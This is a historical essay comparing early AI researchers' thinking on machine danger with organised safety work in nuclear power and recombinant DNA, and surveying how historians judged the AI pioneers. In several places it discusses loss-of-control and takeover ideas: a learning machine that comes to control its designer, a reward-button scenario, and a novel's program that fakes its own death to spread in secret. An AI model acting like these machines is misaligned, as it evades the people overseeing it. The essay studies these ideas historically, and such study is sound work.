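In 1965 a committee of social scientists under the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data centre because government statistics were scattered among many agencies and researchers could not easily combine them. The committee wanted to study the economy, not to watch individuals. But to find out, for example, how people's earnings change after a training course, researchers would have to match training records with tax records by name or number, and a file with those identifiers would also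 be a dossier on each person.

In 1966, Paul Baran, a RAND engineer who had worked out how to send messages through a network in small blocks, warned a congressional committee that separate computer systems could endanger privacy once people connected them. The government might therefore acquire something like a national data centre without deciding to build one. Michie later described cities becoming dependent on linked networks in much the same way. Opposition in Congress stopped the proposed data centre, but agencies continued to computerise their own files.

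John McCarthy proposed safeguards that September, in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Marvin Minsky's article on self-improving programs. He wanted people to have the right to read their own files and challenge entries in them. The rules about access would be public, and the system would record every time someone consulted a file. In 1972 he argued that policy on human-level AI could wait, but he had not waited to propose safeguards for data banks, probably because he already understood how they worked and what could go wrong.

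In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, revealed that the Army was keeping files on the lawful political activities of civilians. Senate hearings followed. The legal scholar Alan Westin and Michael Baker, however, visited 55 organisations for a study published in 1972, and found that computers had not yet given them the sweeping new powers of surveillance that critics described. Most were keeping the same kinds of records as before. These findings were much less reassuring about the future, because computers were becoming cheaper.

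That year the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed an advisory committee, which Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, came to chair. Weizenbaum was a member. In *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) the committee proposed five principles of fair information practice, and Congress built most of them into the Privacy Act of 1974:

| Principle of 1973 | What the Privacy Act required of federal agencies |
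|---|---|
| No system of personal records may be secret | Publish a notice describing each system |
| People can find out what is on record about them and how it is used | Let people see and copy their own records |
| Information collected for one purpose may not serve another without consent | Get written consent before disclosing a record, with a list of exceptions |
| People can correct or amend their records | Consider requests for correction, and note any disagreement that remains |
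| Organisations must ensure that data are reliable and take precautions against misuse | Keep records accurate and secure, and face lawsuits for some failures |

The principles were practical because nobody had to predict what computers would be able to do. They put duties on whoever kept the records, whether on paper or on a computer, and an outsider could check whether an agency had published a notice or answered a request. The Watergate scandal also helped the act pass, because members of both parties had seen what officials might do with private information. President Gerald Ford signed it on the last day of 1974.

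The act was weaker than the committee's proposals. It did not cover private companies, and it allowed exemptions for law enforcement and intelligence files. It also let agencies disclose records without consent for any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose, which agencies could interpret broadly. Armer, who had defended research on intelligent machines in 1960, was still worried when he wrote on computer technology and surveillance in 1975 for Berkeley's magazine, by then called *Computers and People*. He recalled an exercise in which specialists designed a system for the Soviet secret police to watch everyone in the country without attracting attention. They chose an electronic payment system, which people would use willingly and which would record where they were.

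### Did anyone apply this reasoning to AI?

AI researchers took part in these campaigns as individuals. Weizenbaum worked on both missile defence and privacy, and McCarthy thought about data banks early. The AI laboratories had no organised part in either campaign. The disputes at Garmisch were mainly among people who wrote operating systems and programming languages.

The case against Safeguard would have applied at least as strongly to a learning machine. Programmers could in principle read all of Safeguard's instructions, but a learning program's behaviour also depends on the examples it has been given. Wiener came close to this point in 1960 with his example of the war machine, as did Weizenbaum in 1976 when he criticised programs that nobody understands. Neither turned it into a standard that an AI program had to meet before use, and there is little sign that any AI researcher of the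 period did.

Some people drew the opposite conclusion, that the remedy for unreliable machines was more intelligent ones. When Berkeley's magazine published Pickering's fears in 1958, Louis Sutro, a reader in Massachusetts, replied that it was unintelligent to put nuclear weapons under unreliable controls, but that people might not be able to avoid this by themselves. He hoped computers would help by amplifying human intelligence. In 1972, the Serbelloni group similarly proposed programs that could understand other programs.

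The software engineer David Parnas finally connected AI to missile defence in 1985, after he resigned from a panel advising on President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. In one of the essays explaining his resignation, he considered whether AI could make the programme's software reliable and concluded that it would not. Expert systems worried him more than ordinary programs because their designers took rules from watching people and adjusted them until the program seemed to behave well. He saw no reason to trust such a program in situations its designers had not tried.

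## Nuclear power and recombinant DNA: what organised safety work looked like

The computer professionals who campaigned about missile defence and privacy mostly did so in their spare time. In nuclear engineering and molecular biology, safety became part of people's paid work during the same decades. Engineers estimated how often reactor cores would melt and how many people the accidents would kill, and biologists postponed some of their own experiments until they had agreed on precautions.

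### The 1957 reactor study and the liability law

In the mid-1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies could not buy enough insurance. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was working on a law to limit their liability, and asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory made the estimates in a study usually called WASH-740, after its report number. The study considered a hypothetical plant because the country did not yet have a full-size commercial one.

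A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. If the cooling water escapes and the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel melts. In Brookhaven's worst case, the building meant to contain the radioactive material also failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives estimates of up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

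Nobody could calculate how likely this was. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million for each year that a reactor ran (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). But it conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

The liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, took effect on 2 September 1957. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, it passed with little controversy. Companies had to buy a limited amount of private insurance, and the government would pay for further damage up to $500 million, a fourteenth of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The act helped investors more than the people living near a reactor, but the need for insurance had given Congress a reason to ask for a damage estimate.

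The AEC had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed the reactors. George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker's *Licensing Reform and Price-Anderson* describes how AEC officials spent much of the autumn of 1956 resisting the joint committee's request for reports by the agency's safety advisers. One official argued that the advisers would be less candid if they expected the public to read their reports. The commissioners eventually gave Congress the reports but refused to promise any others.

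A mid-1960s update of WASH-740 raised the estimated toll to as many as 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. Hoping to put this number in perspective, the AEC hired a company to estimate the probability of a major accident. From very limited data, the company could say only that a reactor would have such an accident at most once in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion. The staff considered the results useless, and the AEC did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

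### How a fault tree works

The AEC needed a better way to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. In 1972 it hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a study that would combine two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to its possible causes. Bell Laboratories had devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

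Suppose that a reactor's emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and that both run on the same power supply. The numbers here are invented:

| Event | Chance when the cooling is needed |
|---|---|
| First pump fails | 1 in 100 |
| Second pump fails | 1 in 100 |
| Both pumps fail, for unrelated reasons | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared power supply fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| Emergency cooling fails | about 1 in 900 |

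One working pump is enough for cooling, so the analyst multiplies the two pumps' chances of failure. A power failure would also stop the cooling, so the analyst adds its chance to the chance of both pumps failing, which is accurate when both chances are small. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the fuel melts about once in 900,000 years. An analyst who left out power failure would have estimated once in 10 million years.

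Engineers can collect failure records for pumps and valves even if no reactor has ever melted, and in this example the tree shows that a second power supply would help more than a third pump. But multiplying the chances is correct only if the failures are unrelated. A fire, a flood or a careless maintenance crew can disable several parts at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the emergency shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

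### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Rasmussen's study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. By the time it was finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the study as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

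By these estimates, most meltdowns would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold long enough for most of the radioactive material to settle inside. The worst accident would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about one in a billion. The study's executive summary estimated that an accident at one of a hundred reactors would kill 1,000 people once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would. The commission claimed that this figure was accurate to within a factor of five, so the true frequency might be anywhere from once in 200,000 years to once in 5 million years.

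The comparison counted only early deaths. In a later table, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance was estimated to cause 170 extra cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 in thirty years. As the summary stated, these would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancer deaths a year expected anyway in the same population, but the accident would still have caused them.

Criticism of the study led the commission to appoint a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised fault trees and event trees and wanted the commission to use them more. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the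 uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues gave the example of control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The chance that a single rod fails is about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that three neighbouring rods all fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. The ordinary average of the same two probabilities is about one in two million, or 500 times as high, and the team had no good reason to prefer one kind of average to the other.

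Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reply friendlier to the study, still accepted part of this criticism. Drawing on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, it argued that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too pessimistic but that his error bars were 13 times too small.

The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979 and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the method in its policy statement, which a staff lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to the parties in a licensing case that March.

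Ten weeks after the statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators usually planned for. Six months before the accident, the review group had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this finding. So the study was most useful as a list of ways a reactor could fail, which did not depend on its disputed estimate of the total risk.

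### The pause in genetic research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have combined from different organisms. In 1973 biologists showed that they could put it into bacteria, which copy it whenever they divide. Biologists usually worked with *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether *E. coli* given a gene from a tumour virus could infect a laboratory worker and then spread.

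In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten other scientists published a letter on behalf of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Biologists generally observed the voluntary pause.

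About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels of containment and a group of experiments that nobody should do yet:

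| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
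| High | Making an organism that might cause severe disease | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria shown by tests to stay confined |
| Too high for existing precautions | Copying toxin genes or DNA from very dangerous germs | Do not do the experiment yet |

The plan included weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They would be much less dangerous even if somebody made a mistake, whereas an airlock works only if people use it properly. The biologists at Asilomar thought that such bacteria could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

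Berg and colleagues admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They did not know how well laboratory bacteria survived in nature, or whether the added DNA would help or harm the bacteria. Because of this uncertainty, they wanted the strictest precautions at the start and expected to relax them as they learned more. They gave high priority to research on the unanswered questions, and noted that molecular biologists did not usually do such research and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

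The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's recommendations as their model. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned some experiments. Universities had to set up committees to check that laboratories complied, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant. Private companies did not have these grants, so the guidelines did not bind them.

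### Who decided, and what they left out

The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an elite group who hoped to let the science proceed "without undue risk". Critics objected to who attended and what they discussed. The organisers were biologists, including some who wanted to use the technique themselves, and they had deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The summary statement only briefly mentions possible problems with large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause.

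The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. A hundred and fifty people could settle in a few days which experiments needed an airlock, but not whether anyone should alter human genes. The second objection is harder to answer, since people who want to do an experiment are badly placed to judge how much risk their neighbours should accept. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there while a board of ordinary residents studied them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The residents learned enough in only a few months to question the biologists closely, so outsiders could have played a larger part from the beginning.

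The feared epidemics did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. This does not show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody could have known the outcome in 1974 and the delay was short.

### McCarthy's memorandum of 1973

John McCarthy compared AI with both of these technologies in a memorandum dated May 1973, fourteen months before the biologists' letter. McCarthy's *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) was meant to inform decisions about government support, particularly from ARPA. It runs to only six points, and the second concerns danger. His reasoning went roughly like this:

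1. Machines will eventually do any intellectual task that people can do, only faster and more reliably.
2. People will be able to keep such machines from getting out of hand if they want to.
3. Nobody would gain from making an uncontrollable machine, even in a war.
4. AI is therefore "less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology" as a weapon, and the main danger is that "the bad guys" will use it successfully.
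5. Methods of control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence, so there is little that anyone can or should do yet.

McCarthy offered no evidence for the second step. Everyone who runs a reactor wants to keep the fuel from melting, but they can still fail, and Rasmussen needed 60 people to estimate how often they would. In his 1972 letter to Michie, McCarthy himself had described a machine that learns to control its designer, even though the designer had certainly not wanted to lose control.

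The third step is true but does little to support McCarthy's conclusion. A government might accept the risk of a machine it can probably control if it stood to gain a great deal, especially if it thought an enemy was about to do the same. The step also applies to biology, since an uncontrollable plague would be no use to an army whose own soldiers caught it, yet McCarthy ranked biological technology as more dangerous than AI. His first step also counts against that ranking, because designing weapons is an intellectual task, and a machine that could do it better than people would make both other technologies more dangerous.

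His reason for waiting, as in his letter to Michie, was better, since any detailed method of control would have been guesswork. He thought that the field needed better theory first, and that ordinary research on the theory of intelligence was therefore also the best preparation for controlling it. But this reason applies only to machines getting out of hand, not to what he called the main danger, because people can ask who should have a powerful machine without knowing how it works. In the same memorandum he wrote that computer vision was probably ready to be developed into useful military products, but he did not discuss who might misuse them.

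The biologists, by contrast, concluded that they could take precautions despite a similar lack of knowledge. They did not know which combinations of genes were dangerous, but an airlock holds back a harmful bacterium whether or not anyone understands why it is harmful. Some precautions for learning machines could have worked the same way. A laboratory could have let a program give advice but not carry it out, or kept it away from payrolls and weapons until people had watched it for a long time.

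McCarthy also happened to use genetics to gauge the difficulty of AI, guessing that high intelligence was about as hard to produce as an artificial animal, designed in DNA, that would breed true. Biologists were nowhere near making such an animal when they asked for their pause. They had only learned to move pieces of DNA they did not fully understand, but that was enough to worry them. A field can therefore become dangerous well before it reaches the goal its members use to measure progress.

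### Why AI had nothing similar

The three fields differed in several ways when their members considered the dangers:

| | Reactors, 1957 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone create the hazard with existing methods? | Yes | Possibly | No, for loss of control |
| Had an accident harmed the public? | No | No | No |
| Could experts trace a physical route to harm? | Yes | In part | No |
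| Did a regulator or insurer need an estimate? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the military pay for much of the work? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did experts think serious harm was remote? | Very unlikely, but possible at any time | They did not know | Mostly decades away or more |

The lack of an accident does little to explain why AI had no comparable safety work. Accidents had damaged small reactors in Canada and Idaho before 1957, but none had hurt the public, and no one had fallen ill from recombinant DNA when Berg's committee wrote its letter.

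Military funding is not a good general explanation either. The AEC made nuclear weapons, and Rasmussen's team took its methods from the Defense Department and NASA. Biologists had civilian sponsors, but much of the equipment for containing deadly germs came from the Army's biological weapons laboratories. Armed forces have good reasons to prevent accidents with their own weapons. Dependence on ARPA may still have made AI researchers reluctant to discuss dangers with it, but ARPA could have made precautions a condition of its grants, as the NIH did.

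Insurers and regulators mattered much more in the nuclear case. Congress would have had less reason to request WASH-740 without the liability bill, and the Rasmussen study would not have taken the form it did without reactor licensing. AI laboratories sold almost nothing, so no customer or insurer asked them what a failure might cost. But genetic research had no special regulator in 1974 either. The biologists asked their main sponsor to become something like one, and AI researchers could have made the same request.

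Nobody drew a fault tree for a machine takeover because there was no physical mechanism to analyse. There were no failure rates to put into it, and any numbers would have been even more arbitrary than the ones for control rods. The biologists at Asilomar organised precautions without such numbers. They ranked their experiments by judgment, which they could do because they knew what they were trying to contain and where it was. They could also borrow existing rules for handling germs. They or their staff would probably have been the first to fall ill, a personal risk that a researcher running a learning program in 1973 did not take.

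The best explanation for the difference is that AI did not yet present a working hazard and researchers believed one was far off. Berg and his colleagues could name experiments that someone might do within weeks, whereas AI researchers could not name one that might produce an uncontrollable machine, and most of them expected human-level machines to take decades. The history of computing supports this, because computer professionals did organise against missile defence, which engineers were already building, and over data banks, which were already in use.

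Even so, this explains the lack of safeguards better than the lack of study. Brookhaven's staff had worked out the consequences of an accident at a hypothetical plant, although they knew how much radioactive material it would contain. Half of the researchers who answered Michie's question on takeover thought the risk was more than negligible. They also had an example in Berg's letter, which made a request that required very little knowledge. A similar letter could have asked researchers not to put a learning program in charge of anything important until someone had found out how it might get its rewards. In 1973 this would hardly have restricted their work, because none of their programs was good enough for anyone to want to give it such a role.

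## What historians have claimed and what the archives show

Later writers disagree about whether the founders of AI overlooked its dangers or noticed them and did little. Some of these writers relied on the founders' books and articles, some on interviews with them, and others on their letters.

### Did the pioneers give safety "no lip service"?

The best-known charge of neglect comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about machines far cleverer than people. Just after quoting I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, Bostrom makes three claims about the pioneers of AI:

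| Claim about the pioneers | How Bostrom qualifies it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They did not consider AI more capable than people | "mostly" | Minsky, McCarthy and Good all wrote about it |
| They did not accept that their work might involve risk | "for the most part" | About half of those who answered Michie's question on takeover thought the risk more than negligible |
| They gave "no lip service", let alone serious thought, to safety or ethics | Only in an endnote that lists exceptions | Good's call for an association, Fredkin's warnings, McCarthy's reward button |

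The third claim covers only concerns about creating artificial minds and "potential computer overlords", so the campaigns over jobs, missile defence and personal files are not evidence against it.

The first claim is the weakest, because at least three of the field's most prominent founders had thought about machines that surpass people. Muehlhauser quotes Minsky, then 33, as saying in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". Minsky added that Simon and his colleagues probably agreed. In a 1972 letter, McCarthy argued that a machine equal to a person would not stay equal for long.

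The phrase "no lip service" is also too strong, since Bostrom himself names Wiener, Fredkin and a 1970 paper by Good in an endnote. McCarthy's reward button was in a private letter, so Bostrom can hardly be blamed for missing it, but Rob Kling had complained in print in 1973 that AI researchers' periodic attention to social impacts was a ritual, which is much the same as calling it lip service.

Bostrom's claim that there was little serious thought about how to control a very capable machine is better supported. Wiener, Good and McCarthy each wrote at most a few pages on the problem, and no AI laboratory of the period is known to have assigned anyone to it.

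Bostrom finds the silence astonishing partly because the pioneers expected human-level machines soon. Around 1960, Simon and Minsky did expect this. But by 1972 the median estimate in Michie's poll was fifty years, and Muehlhauser found few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level machines even as a medium-term possibility. The silence of the late 1970s is therefore less puzzling than that of the early 1960s.

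In his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) questioned how quickly machine intelligence could grow and asked for more practical proposals, but described the historical chapter without disputing it. Burden (2023), in a history of research on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the subject as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". The early work was not a discipline, but the best of it was more than pure speculation. Wiener reasoned from an existing learning program, and Samuel had already published a list of the ways it went wrong.

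### Muehlhauser's timeline

Two years before Bostrom's book came out, Muehlhauser collected early warnings in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted under the name lukeprog. Its thirteen dated entries run from 1863 to 1993. He included significant new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe and left out works that discussed only whether AI was possible or when it would arrive.

One entry concerns John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first modern computers. In 1948 he observed that a machine that builds other machines usually builds simpler ones, but argued that this need not be true above a certain level of complexity. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said the process could then become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. Good described an intelligence explosion ten years later. Von Neumann's argument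 was about complexity in general, and he drew no conclusion about danger in the passages Muehlhauser quotes.

Several entries are fiction. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They obey by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks, then fakes its own death to grow in secret.

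Good has three of the thirteen entries, but Wiener, McCarthy, Michie and Weizenbaum have none. The list probably omits Wiener because it includes only new ideas, and Williamson had already imagined a machine that does harm by following its instructions. But a novelist only has to make such a machine believable in a story, while Wiener explained why people might build one and why its operators would notice the harm too late. A list of first appearances credits whoever mentioned a danger first, even if someone else was the first to analyse it.

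Such a list also can't show how common a worry was. Muehlhauser concluded, more modestly, that these ideas changed as they passed from person to person, rather than coming all at once from "a Few Great Men." When a reader asked why the history was worth the effort, he answered that it might reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but he didn't.

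### Insiders and later historians

Pamela McCorduck had published two novels before she wrote *Machines Who Think* (1979). On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she recalls thinking of a novel about "these weird people in AI" one summer at Stanford. She decided to interview them and write a history instead, which she says was much harder than she expected.

Her friendships gave her evidence that nobody else had. Without her interviews there would be little record of what Fredkin feared, or of how his colleagues reacted when he raised the subject. But she tended to see events as her friends did. Describing the 1970 *Life* article that contained Minsky's disputed prediction, she wrote that the AI community felt "victimized" by "outright lies". The community had good grounds in this case, because Muehlhauser found plain errors in the article, including the claim that a robot which, in Daniel Crevier's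 words, "could barely negotiate straight corridors" could explore the Moon for months.

Crevier's 1993 history is also sympathetic to the founders, although he wrote that their timetable had been "way ahead of reality". Powell argues that both books celebrate heroic pioneers and make a critic such as Weizenbaum look like an intruder. This is probably a fair description of the books overall, but it doesn't fit McCorduck's treatment of Fredkin, a pioneer whose fears she described at length.

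Later historians have been more interested in institutions and dissent. Powell's account draws on several of them:

- James Fleck, who in 1982 described AI's leading researchers as an "establishment", a group connected closely enough to count as a community.
- Ronald Kline, who studied how the Dartmouth meeting grew out of cybernetics and the theory of automata.
- Jonnie Penn, whose 2020 dissertation examined the origins of AI in the United States.
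- Shunryu Colin Garvey, who in 2021 wrote about AI's "discontents", meaning people who doubt, reject or try to reform it.
- Zachary Loeb, who traced Weizenbaum's debts to thinkers outside computing and described him as lonely within it.

Powell adds that someone could belong to the establishment and still be a discontent, as Michie was. Her account explains the evidence better than a simple division between builders and critics, since the builders wrote down many of the dangers themselves. But Powell and Bostrom both make present-day arguments that give them reason to find opposite faults in the founders. Bostrom wants readers to take superintelligence seriously, while Powell compares the men who met at the Villa Serbelloni with researchers today who, in her view, think about distant machines and neglect harms that will come sooner.

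Historians have kept returning to the original documents. In December 2024, researchers got ELIZA running again from code in Weizenbaum's papers. *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), from Dartmouth's Rauner Library, describes the 1956 Dartmouth meeting as a rolling series of talks with a changing cast, over six to eight weeks. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls it a five-week gathering, because the foundation agreed to pay for five weeks. Funders' files are excellent evidence of what people planned but less reliable evidence of what they did.

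### How a file corrected Margaret Boden

In 2016 Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, wrote that when some researchers met on Lake Como to discuss AI and society, McCarthy "refused to join them" because he thought it too soon. She seems to have misjudged the early debate, which is surprising given her own part in it. According to the University of Sussex's *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, she was addressing AI's social implications while others were building computers, and her 1977 book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* became a set text at Harvard and MIT.

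The Rockefeller Foundation's file on the meeting lists McCarthy as an expert speaker and contains the remarks he prepared two months beforehand. A list drawn up in advance can include people who later drop out, but Powell also found the conclusion that the participants signed together. McCarthy did have doubts about the meeting, and Boden may have heard about them and remembered them as a refusal, though this is only a guess.

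The correction matters because Boden's was the only earlier historical account Powell found that mentions the meeting. McCarthy went to Italy with eleven points to make, including one about a machine that learns to control its designer, but a reader of Boden would have concluded that he was unwilling to discuss the consequences of his work.

Powell makes a smaller mistake of her own by placing McCarthy at MIT in 1972, about nine years after he left to found the Stanford laboratory. This does not affect her argument, but anyone using her list to count participants from each university would get the wrong totals.

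### Where the records are

The Rockefeller Archive Center in New York State has some of the most revealing material and has digitised much of it. Its files on computing go back to the 1930s, when the Rockefeller Foundation paid for a huge mechanical computer at MIT. In the 1940s the foundation also supported Wiener's work on feedback in the human body with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Foundation staff wrote frankly to one another, so historians can read what they thought of applicants as well as what applicants told them. But by the centre's account, the foundation's support for computer science peaked with the Dartmouth meeting, because military and corporate money took over. Some of the best open records therefore concern a $7,500 grant and a five-day meeting, although ARPA was spending millions.

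Michie announced a long study in a 1973 article in *Nature*, but his letters to Lord Balfour show that it did not go ahead. A historian who read only the article might assume that it did. Michie's papers are in the British Library in London.

The Online Archive of California lists the folders in one large batch of McCarthy's papers, which are at Stanford, and the labels give some idea of how he saw the debate. They include "Anti-Technology", which covers 1972 to 1976, "Optimism", "Automation", "Social Articles" and "Weizen", for Weizenbaum. Four folders concern Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy, a group that supported nuclear power, so McCarthy was willing to give time to a public campaign about technology when he agreed with its aims. No label in the batch refers to the control or safety of intelligent machines, but this is weak evidence of what he thought, since his most interesting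 remarks on the subject turned up in someone else's files.

Two other collections preserve less formal evidence. The Stanford AI laboratory backed up its computer to tape from 1972 to 1990, and Bruce Baumgart, a former student, has recovered many of the files, including drafts and messages that would otherwise have been lost. The Computer History Museum in California owns the robot Shakey and has recorded long interviews with researchers. Most of the interviews took place decades after the events, when the researchers already knew which of their predictions had failed.

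The papers of Nils Nilsson, who could not accept Michie's invitation to the Villa Serbelloni, are also at Stanford and open to researchers, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Nils John Nilsson papers*.

### Who is missing

The largest gaps in the evidence concern companies and governments. Recollections published decades later cannot settle whether IBM cut its AI research to calm its customers, because answering that requires knowing what its managers told one another. Classified work is even harder to judge. Howard Campaigne of the National Security Agency was reading Good's drafts in the early 1960s, but public records do not show whether anyone at the agency discussed Good's warnings.

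The records also leave out women who were present. William Olson, who ran the Villa Serbelloni, wrote that he had "no choice" but to accept Jean Hayes Michie as a legitimate member of the 1972 meeting, but afterwards he still grouped her with the participants' wives as "non-conferees". The file contains an argument about her status but nothing she said about machine intelligence, although she later published on the subject with her husband.

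Private letters are occasionally useful evidence. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff quotes a July 1956 letter to Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants, from his girlfriend, Louise. Louise asked what he and "Marv" (Marvin Minsky) had been doing, since Minsky's wife, Gloria, had heard no more about it than she had.

Most histories in English contain little about other countries. The Italian historian Cordeschi (2007) writes that AI reached the rest of Europe only after Michie had taken it up at Edinburgh. Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, who had also worked with Japan's trade ministry, attended the Serbelloni meeting, but Powell attributes no opinion to him.

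More is known about the Soviet Union, where official philosophers condemned cybernetics as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s. By the end of the decade it was respectable. In a Moscow lecture in 1961, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov said he saw no reason in principle why machines could not live and think. He thought people should give up their foolish fear of automata that imitate them and take satisfaction in being able to create them. Paul Armer had taken much the same view of this fear at RAND in 1960.

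Soviet and American researchers also knew one another. A Moscow chess program beat one from McCarthy's laboratory in a four-game match in 1966 and 1967, with two wins and two draws, and the field's international conference met in Tbilisi in 1975. McCarthy kept a folder on the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Ershov covering 1967 to 1982, and another of correspondence from 1975 with the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which speculates about future technology, has a section on the dangers of "electrocracy", or government by machines. The book came out a year before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, but a full English translation did not appear until 2013.
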